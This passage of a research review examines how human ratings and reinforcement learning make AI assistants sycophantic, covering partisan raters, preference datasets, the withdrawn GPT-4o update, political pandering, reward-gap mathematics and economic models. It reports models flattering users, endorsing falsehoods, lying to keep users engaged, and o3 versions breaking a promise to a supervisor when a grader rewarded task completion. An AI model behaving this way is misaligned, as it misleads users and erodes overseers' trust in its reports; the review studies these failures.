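Participants each chose a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. If the partisan chose 5 percent for the rise in crime, he should trust a message that the rise was larger as much as a message that it was smaller. But participants put more trust in messages that favoured their own party. Their earlier beliefs could not explain the difference, because the design had already accounted for them.

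Participants did not know the correct answers when they judged the messages, so they were not knowingly approving falsehoods. A rater with the same bias could choose the inflated crime figure while sincerely trying to pick the accurate one. Fact-checking could help that rater, provided they trust the fact-checker.

### Fact-checkers with political leanings

People may distrust a fact-checker that seems to be on the other political side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this with 705 Americans in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They used GPT-5.1 to build a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot to check headlines. Each bot had instructions to reflect its ideology and searched news outlets that matched its politics. It also had to consult fact-checking organisations if possible and begin its reply by calling the headline true, false or unverifiable.

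Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a bot about each headline, and then rated the headlines again. Half of the headlines were false. In the first study, 412 people checked four headlines with each bot. In the second, 293 people chose one bot for all eight. The table shows the average change in their trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
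|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bots' correct and incorrect verdicts both influenced people. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The averages for wrong verdicts are less certain, because the bots were wrong in a minority of cases and those headlines may have been unusually confusing.

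How far participants thought a bot was from their own political views did not affect how much it reduced their trust in false headlines. But in the first study, when a politically distant bot confirmed a true headline, it raised trust less if the headline also went against the participant's politics.

He and colleagues also report that in the second study, trust fell less for false headlines that suited people's politics. This would be evidence that people cling to falsehoods they like, but the printed coefficient for political distance is positive, which would mean that trust fell less for headlines that opposed people's politics. The first study found no such effect in either direction, so this result deserves little weight.

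Given a choice, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. They may have wanted a bot that agreed with them, or they may have thought its listed news outlets were more reliable. Perceived reliability probably played some part, because 75 percent of moderates also picked the left-leaning bot.

These experiments show what people believed after a fact-check, not whether they liked it. A partisan could accept that crime has fallen and still give the answer a thumbs-down because it undercut his argument. He et al. analysed trust in headlines, so their results cannot show how often this happens.

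### When an assistant seems to belong to the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about the assistant's politics but kept its task the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT was told to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

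Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources friendly to the other party. A second group read a stronger warning that also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans). A third group read only that AI models can be biased and that companies try to correct this, and the control group read nothing.

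| | No warning | Lighter party warning | Stronger party warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the mistaken claim (0–4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Persuasion lost because of the warning | – | 23% | 28% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the stronger warning's effect runs from 16 to 40 percent. That warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Both party warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general warning about bias did, so people were reacting to the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured their opponents. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

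People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards they rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less willing to let AI challenge their political and economic opinions again. A true answer can therefore lose approval because of the side it seems to come from. The warnings worked whether or not the mistaken claim fitted the participant's party, which also suggests the source mattered more than the claim.

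But ChatGPT still had nearly three quarters of its usual effect after the stronger warning. The experiment shows that looking like an opponent can reduce an assistant's effect. It does not show that looking like an ally can increase it, because no participants were told that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

Some chatbots already have political reputations. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.7 million fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on the social network X in 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. In the paper's experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both systems changed participants' beliefs. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

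### From politicians to assistants

People are unlikely to extend the loyalty that protects politicians to an assistant they don't associate with a political side. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. The reactions to Grok suggest that people could start to associate chatbots with a side as chatbots gain reputations. This could also happen if chatbots adapt to each user's politics.

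Experiments with AI give mixed results on whether people are lenient because they like the claim, rather than the speaker. People slightly preferred arguments for their own side on questions of value, and they were too quick to trust factual claims that suited them. But they accepted corrections from bots whose politics they opposed.

None of these experiments gave raters the facts and asked them to choose between a true answer that hurts their side and a false one that helps it. Stray and colleagues left questions of fact for later. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall planned to test topics where the facts are clear, and Hall told Harrison that people might see even a plainly factual tone as biased.

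Such a test should separate the truth of an answer from the side it supports. For example, it could give the partisan two answers that criticise the governing party's record on crime, one with the true figure and one with the inflated figure. Galak and Critcher's results suggest that most raters would choose the one with the true figure.

The harder comparison is between an inflated figure that supports the partisan's criticism and a true figure that undermines it. In Stray and colleagues' study, people rated an argument against their side 0.27 points lower than an argument for it. If raters treat an unwelcome statistic like an unwelcome opinion, the true answer would start at a similar disadvantage, and they would prefer it only if they valued accuracy enough to make up the difference.

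## What preference records and released chatbots show

Researchers collected the ratings in these experiments to study people, but some companies have published ratings they collected to train assistants. The companies' ratings show what people choose when nobody has asked them to think about flattery.

### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed raters' choices between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was better written, more truthful or closer to the user's views. Each feature scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. They then fitted a statistical model that gave each feature a weight and predicted the rater's choice from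 the weighted sum. It was right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer won, but the effect was modest. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

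This analysis counts agreement the same whether the user is right or wrong. But an assistant isn't flattering the baker if it agrees when she correctly says her rent is high. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score each answer from 0 to 6 for agreeableness. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judges' about 92 percent of the time.

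They examined three sets of preference data. In Anthropic's data, paid workers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from competing models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than its rival minus how often it was less agreeable.

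| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery, since much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right. A reward model could still learn from such cases to score agreement highly, even where the user is wrong.

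Chatbot Arena's votes on mistaken moral claims are the clearest exception. They resemble the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants gave higher ratings to advice that took their side in a quarrel. The preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as large when the stakes were high (16.3 points, against 7.8 otherwise), while in Anthropic's data it was much smaller when the stakes were high (2.9 against 12.5). The instructions and the raters may explain some of these differences, but the three datasets also contain different questions and answers.

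*ELEPHANT* (2025) looks at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other collections. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the problem. In these records, people seem to have favoured a gentle manner more than false judgements about the problem.

### What the records leave out

None of these records shows that a rater knew an answer was false and chose it anyway. AI models added the labels for agreement and validity afterwards, so the rater may never have noticed the error. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. The answers in a pair also differ in length, detail and style, so a false answer may have won for other reasons.

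A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues came closer to separating these reasons by varying how hard a falsehood was to recognise. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them by the plausibility Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned them. For each one, they obtained a flattering answer that argued convincingly for the misconception, a bare correction, and a helpful correction that explained the mistake. They generated 4,096 versions of the flattering answer and used a reward model to pick the most appealing.

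The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, scored the flattering answer higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections did much better when they were as informative as the flattering answer. The model usually scored these helpful corrections higher, but for the most plausible misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

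The researchers then showed the flattering answers and helpful corrections to crowd workers, who could not look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. If they had simply liked agreement, plausibility should have made little difference, so many of them were probably fooled. However, they were judging answers to someone else's misconception, and a person who holds the belief might also be reluctant to give it up.

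### Missing an error after looking for it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people catch an AI model's mistakes when they are trying to. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right about three quarters of the time.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, questioned an OpenAI chatbot, and then answered again. The probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from about 53 to 81 percent. They moved towards its wrong answers as well as its right ones, though by less. Their final answers were right 71 percent of the time, which was worse than if they had copied the chatbot.

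Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They relied on the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall.

The second study gave people more time and more reason to be careful. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge 48 questions over several weeks. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final judgment. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4, which did not help overall.

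On average, doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right. Both groups were right on about 73 or 74 percent of questions, no better than ten people who did the research without seeing the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Once people expect the model to be right, they may treat every detail they can confirm as support for its conclusion. The experiments did not vary how much participants trusted the model, so they do not isolate the effect of that expectation. Some people might also have found misleading evidence online without seeing GPT-4's answer.

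The participants had no political or personal reason to prefer one translation into Lojban over another, but they still came to accept false answers. Raters in ordinary training may have less time and no access to the facts, so they could be approving many false answers because they don't notice that the answers are false.

Thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude fit this explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations in which users seemed to adopt false beliefs because of the assistant received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which the assistant had distorted users' value judgments or actions received a much lower share. Users may have been happy with false beliefs because they didn't know they were false, but may have regretted decisions whose consequences they felt.

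### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval encouraging bad behaviour in a chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Besides adding users' thumbs ratings to the training rewards, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

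OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour looked good before the launch, and ratings and usage from a small group of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed the testers' suspicion. It trusted the users' reactions, which it later described as the wrong call.

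By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

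The users who tried the model liked it, so their short-term approval failed to reveal the fault. It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the fault, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its early assessment did not test the effect of removing one change at a time.

The episode also doesn't show that users wanted to be deceived. Nobody told the people who tried the model that its praise was insincere, and OpenAI later thanked those who had spoken up about the problem. Warmth that may seem pleasant in a single answer becomes suspicious when it appears in every conversation. The complaints are also consistent with the experiment with the two cooks, in which most people wanted the honest taster's opinion.

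### Chatbots that follow a user's politics

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok respond differently to people with different politics. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, ranging from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist. Each character could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. They never stated their ideology outright, but they tried to persuade the chatbot of their positions. They ended the conversation when they thought they had succeeded or never would.

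*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They did so most with extreme and confrontational characters, and sometimes even encouraged political action.

A chatbot can move towards a user's view without saying anything false. For example, the mainstream liberal character believed that claims about illegal immigrants voting were exaggerated, and a chatbot could agree with that based on the evidence. But the chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims depending on which character they were talking to. This is a stronger sign of a problem, because the evidence for a claim does not depend on the listener's politics.

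The researchers also looked for this behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". In each political conversation, they scored the user's wording and ChatGPT's separately, from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

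Across 7,674 observations, Bisbee and colleagues found that a one-point shift in the user's wording was associated with a 0.32-point shift in ChatGPT's wording in the same direction. This number hardly changed when they accounted for the topic, the user's country and the version of ChatGPT. It rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user.

Repeating someone's words is weaker evidence than agreeing with their opinions. A user who asks about "voter fraud" may get an answer that uses the phrase and explains that such fraud is rare. WildChat's users are also unusual, since they sought out a free public version of ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations recorded for research. Only 3 explicitly called themselves conservative, while 39 called themselves liberal. The researchers say the result is evidence that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but doesn't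 measure how common it is.

Researchers in Brazil found similar behaviour in a larger group of 21 models. They tested each one with a left-wing user, with a right-wing user and with no information about the user's politics. All of the models adapted their answers to the user's politics to some degree, Agência FAPESP reports.

### Agreement that ratings did not cause

A chatbot's agreement with users can come from any part of its training or from the conversation it is having. Companies train chatbots partly on approval, but agreement alone doesn't show that ratings caused it.

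*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models learned first to continue ordinary text, then from example conversations, and then from preferences between answers. The table shows how often each model sided with a user who had described their background and opinions on politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50 percent means no tendency to agree.

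| Model | After learning from text | After example conversations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models leaned towards the user before preference training. This may be because a text that opens with someone's opinions often continues in the same spirit. OLMo 3's lean increased most after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Across this test and two others, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

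Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully rule out human ratings as a cause. Leading AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so the tastes of the people who rated those models could have influenced the smaller models indirectly.

The stage at which agreement appears also depends on how researchers test for it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only on text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that text-only models often gave up correct answers under pressure. Such models are also hard to test because they produce many malformed replies.

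Agreement that emerges during preference training does not necessarily reflect what raters like. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can become more sycophantic even when the preference data has nothing to do with agreement. The cause was the choice of the "teacher" model that generated the data.

AI judges can also encourage models to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for appealing values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement and used the instructions for them to train a small model. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests when the judge used in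 training favoured the value, compared with 36.9 percent when that judge favoured its opposite.

A model can also become more agreeable without further training. When the same researchers placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some of the political adaptation in ChatGPT and Grok could have a similar cause, since the simulated users revealed a lot about themselves as they argued.

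Sharma and colleagues observed the effect of a reward model more directly by comparing versions of Claude 2 from different points in its reinforcement learning. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during this training: giving kinder feedback on arguments the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes. Both were present at the start, so earlier training had probably contributed. But a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, and Claude 2's did not. Ratings may therefore help preserve sycophancy that began before reinforcement learning.

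## How a small bias in ratings becomes a habit of the model

Agreeing with the user made raters only modestly more likely to prefer an answer, yet two kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic optimised Claude 2 against a reward model. Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how a modest advantage can have a large effect, tracing it from raters' choices to the reward model's scores and then to the assistant's behaviour.

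### From choices to scores

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The number e is about 2.718. If two answers have the same score, each wins half of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores that would explain a set of choices:

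score of A − score of B = ln(share who choose A / share who choose B)

The natural logarithm, ln, reverses the effect of raising e to a power. The fraction in the brackets is the odds that A wins.

In an example with invented numbers, raters compare two replies to the baker, one that falsely calls her plan strong and one that warns her about the rent. If 55 percent choose the praise, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, which is the reward gap between agreeing with her mistaken belief and correcting it. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90 percent majority for the praise would give a gap of about 2.2.

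### From scores to behaviour

For the last stage of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues study an ideal case in which training finds the best possible compromise between a high score and a low penalty for straying from the starting model. Each answer's probability then changes according to a simple rule:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

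The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the strength of the optimisation. At β = 0 nothing changes, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for straying. When there are only two possible answers, the rule becomes even simpler:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose that before this stage the assistant praised the baker's plan 30 percent of the time and warned her the other 70 percent. The odds of praise were 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

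| Strength of optimisation | The odds of praise are multiplied by | How often the assistant praises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 | 30% |
| β = 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| β = 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

Only 55 percent of raters preferred praise, but at β = 10 the assistant praises the plan far more often than that. Training keeps pushing it towards the answer with the higher score, even if nearly half of the raters wanted the other one.

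The size of the change also depends on the starting rate. If the assistant had praised the plan only 1 percent of the time, the same ratings would raise that rate to about 3 percent at β = 5 and 7 percent at β = 10. So a model that already gives the right answer regardless of what the user thinks changes little.

A real assistant can answer a question in a huge number of ways, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition more generally using covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. They label each of the starting model's answers 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Sycophancy on a question increases exactly when this label has a positive covariance with e^(β × score). In other words, agreeing answers must be more common among the high-scoring answers than among answers in general.

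Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the averages.

### A bias that a simple majority can hide

Shapira and colleagues also define "labeller bias", the bias in raters' choices that produces a reward gap. Calculating it means pairing every agreeing answer with every correcting answer, taking the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and averaging the results, with more weight given to answers the model writes more often. This average equals the reward gap if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly. If the formula fits only roughly, a positive bias still guarantees a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the error.

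This measure can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine in ten of the flattering replies to the baker are moderate and beat the warning 60 percent of the time. The rest call her a genius and win only 1 percent of the time. Flattery then wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the labeller bias is slightly negative, at −0.09, because the logarithm gives a near-certain loss a lot of weight.

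Even with a negative average, the baker can end up with more flattery. With these invented numbers, very weak optimisation would make flattery slightly rarer. But at β = 5, the "genius" replies would almost disappear, moderately flattering ones would become much more common, and flattery as a whole would rise from 30 to about 75 percent.

Extreme scores can also favour honesty. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing answers score higher on average but a few corrections score exceptionally well. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy, while strong optimisation reduces it. A few excellent honest answers can therefore reduce sycophancy more than many mediocre ones, provided the assistant sometimes writes them.

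### How often rewards favour the user's mistake

To see how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added signs of what the user believed. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat if you don't exercise. In others the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

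On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when the user suggested an answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so optimisation should usually reduce agreement with mistakes like these.

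The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Generating more answers selects more strongly for high scores without any further training. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive reward gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

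These figures may partly reflect a preference for style, because instructions to support the user probably produced more encouraging answers and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Companies often use much larger reward models trained on private data, and those models may have fewer or more positive gaps.

### Two political camps

When a falsehood pleases one side and annoys the other, the reward gap depends on who does the rating. Suppose raters compare the true crime figure with the inflated one, and 70 percent of raters on the partisan's side prefer the inflated figure, compared with 20 percent on the other side. These numbers are also invented, since Stray and colleagues measured approval of one-sided opinions, not of false statistics. Assume also that the assistant gives the inflated figure 30 percent of the time before training.

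| Who rates the answers | Raters who prefer the inflated figure | Reward gap | How often the assistant gives it at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally | 45% | −0.20 | 14% |
| 70% from the partisan's side | 55% | +0.20 | 54% |
| Only the partisan's side | 70% | +0.85 | 97% |

The three assistants start out identical and learn from people with the same tastes, but end up with very different habits. Panels reward the falsehood once more than 60 percent of the raters belong to the partisan's side. An evenly split panel rejects it only because the other side dislikes it more strongly than the partisan's side likes it. If 90 percent of the partisan's side had preferred the falsehood, 55 percent of an evenly split panel would have preferred it, and the panel would have rewarded it.

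Users who rate their own conversations resemble the last row of the table. The partisan asks about crime in a way that reveals his politics, gets an answer that suits him, and gives it a thumbs-up. Supporters of the governing party never see that answer, so they can't rate it down. In their own conversations, the pleasing falsehood might be that crime has halved. Even if each party has the same number of users, a company could end up rewarding both falsehoods.

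A small bias in ratings can become a habit because the reward model scores an answer together with the conversation before it. Shapira and colleagues point out that labellers can favour answers that agree with the user on either side of the same issue. The reward model may then learn to score agreement highly, whatever the user believes. They conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, because people who hold a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. They did not test this, but it would apply to thumbs ratings like those OpenAI used for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

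### Copies of one model with different audiences

A one-sided audience also has this effect in experiments with real language models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of the same model on choices by simulated users. 90 percent of these users were Democrats for one copy and 90 percent were Republicans for the other. Each simulated user favoured the answers most popular with their party in Pew Research Center surveys.

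The researchers then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated the experiment five times with each of three models. The copies chose different answers on 41 percent of the questions for Qwen, 21 percent for GPT-OSS and 12 percent for Mistral. Some of these differences could be due to chance in training, but in every run the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers more popular with Democrats on average. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 percent of the questions for Qwen and 4 percent for Mistral, as one would expect if β were lower.

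In a smaller test with one run per condition, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's own audience with a sample of the whole survey population. The copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of questions when they had separate audiences, but on only 3.8 percent when both learned from the whole population.

But pooling feedback may not prevent a model from adapting to each user. In another exploratory test, the researchers trained models on a balanced mixture of feedback that included each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 percent. A company with politically balanced users could therefore still end up with an assistant that tells each side what it likes.

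These experiments used simulated users, opinion questions, and deliberately extreme majorities of 90 percent. They support the claim that the audience can shape the model, but they don't support the invented percentages for the crime figure.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

One way to stop the reward from increasing sycophancy is to subtract something from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. For each prompt, one averages e^(β × score) separately over the agreeing and the correcting answers:

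penalty = ln(average for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers) / β

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the baker's case the penalty is 0.20, equal to the reward gap, so the assistant would continue to praise her plan 30 percent of the time. For the crime figure rated only by the partisan's side, the penalty is 0.85. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the behaviour learned from RLHF the least. It does not penalize agreement with true beliefs.

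The penalty cannot remove sycophancy that was already there, so the baker would still hear false praise in three conversations out of ten. It also requires a detector for answers that agree with the user, and a way to know when the user's belief is false. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. Strong optimisation is likely to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, an assistant could avoid the penalty by praising the baker's recipes and not mentioning the rent.

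Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing power, so the researchers also propose a single penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase only on average. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The researchers did not test their own penalty, so it is unclear how much of ordinary training's usefulness it would preserve.

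### Advisers that profit from pleasing people

Unlike Shapira's equations, two recent economic models include a user who suspects flattery and discounts it. In both models, suspicion helps only up to a point.

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that benefits only when the user keeps talking. The chatbot knows whether the user needs support and the user doesn't, but the user knows how often the chatbot lies and takes this into account. During training, the developer chooses how often the chatbot will lie.

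Suppose that 30 percent of users need support, and that users keep talking only if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that they need it. The chatbot does best by telling everyone who needs support that they need it, and telling 43 percent of the other users the same thing. In total, 60 percent of users then hear that they need support, and half of them do. This just meets the 50 percent threshold, so if the chatbot lied any more often, users would stop talking to it.

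Sceptical users hear fewer lies, and if they required a 75 percent chance, the chatbot could lie to only 14 percent of those who are fine. Users also have some protection if they can judge how they are doing. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the rate falls from 43 to 11 percent.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies do not make users worse off. That is true compared with never talking to a chatbot, which would leave users equally well off. But users would do better with a chatbot that always told the truth and that they believed. With the model's payoffs, their average benefit in this example would be 0.50 instead of 0.35.

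The chatbot lies by telling healthy people that they are unwell, which is hardly pleasing to hear. This model of engagement shows that rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking can encourage lies even if users don't enjoy them and don't trust the chatbot blindly.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, assume instead that the AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off users feel, which is closer to an assistant trained on approval. Their AI has more information than the user about some relevant fact and tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

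Users who expect the tilt can correct for its predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. If the partisan knows that his assistant always makes crime sound worse, he can discount the alarming tone, but he can't recover details that never affected its answer. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political wishes start to distort their factual beliefs.

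In this model, better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with what they already believe, as when the partisan wants to hear that crime has risen but suspects that it has fallen. Egorov and Sonin also suggest a way to test real assistants. A researcher can vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately and work out how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even if the researcher can't change the facts.

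### Learning what the grader wants

Besides making certain answers more common, training could teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

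The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

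| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave similar results. In tests on harmless questions of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less when users and leadership disagreed with each other, so the model had not just become more responsive to every authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on some coding tests but small or uncertain on others.

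The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a person, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. But if a model learned to treat human raters the same way, it could tell people pleasing falsehoods whenever it expected them to approve, even on subjects no rater had seen. The same tendency would make it more honest if it believed raters reward honesty.

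### The size of the bias and the reasons behind it

The equations show how a given bias changes behaviour, but the bias has to be estimated from data, and it may be zero. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants did not prefer more sycophantic AI advice, and the information in the advice generally outweighed the effect of the sycophancy. If raters have no preference for agreement, the reward gap is zero and even strong optimisation will not create one. Shapira and colleagues found positive gaps on a large minority of factual prompts, which suggests that the bias varies from task to task. The values of β in the examples are illustrative, because real training only approximates the ideal formula.

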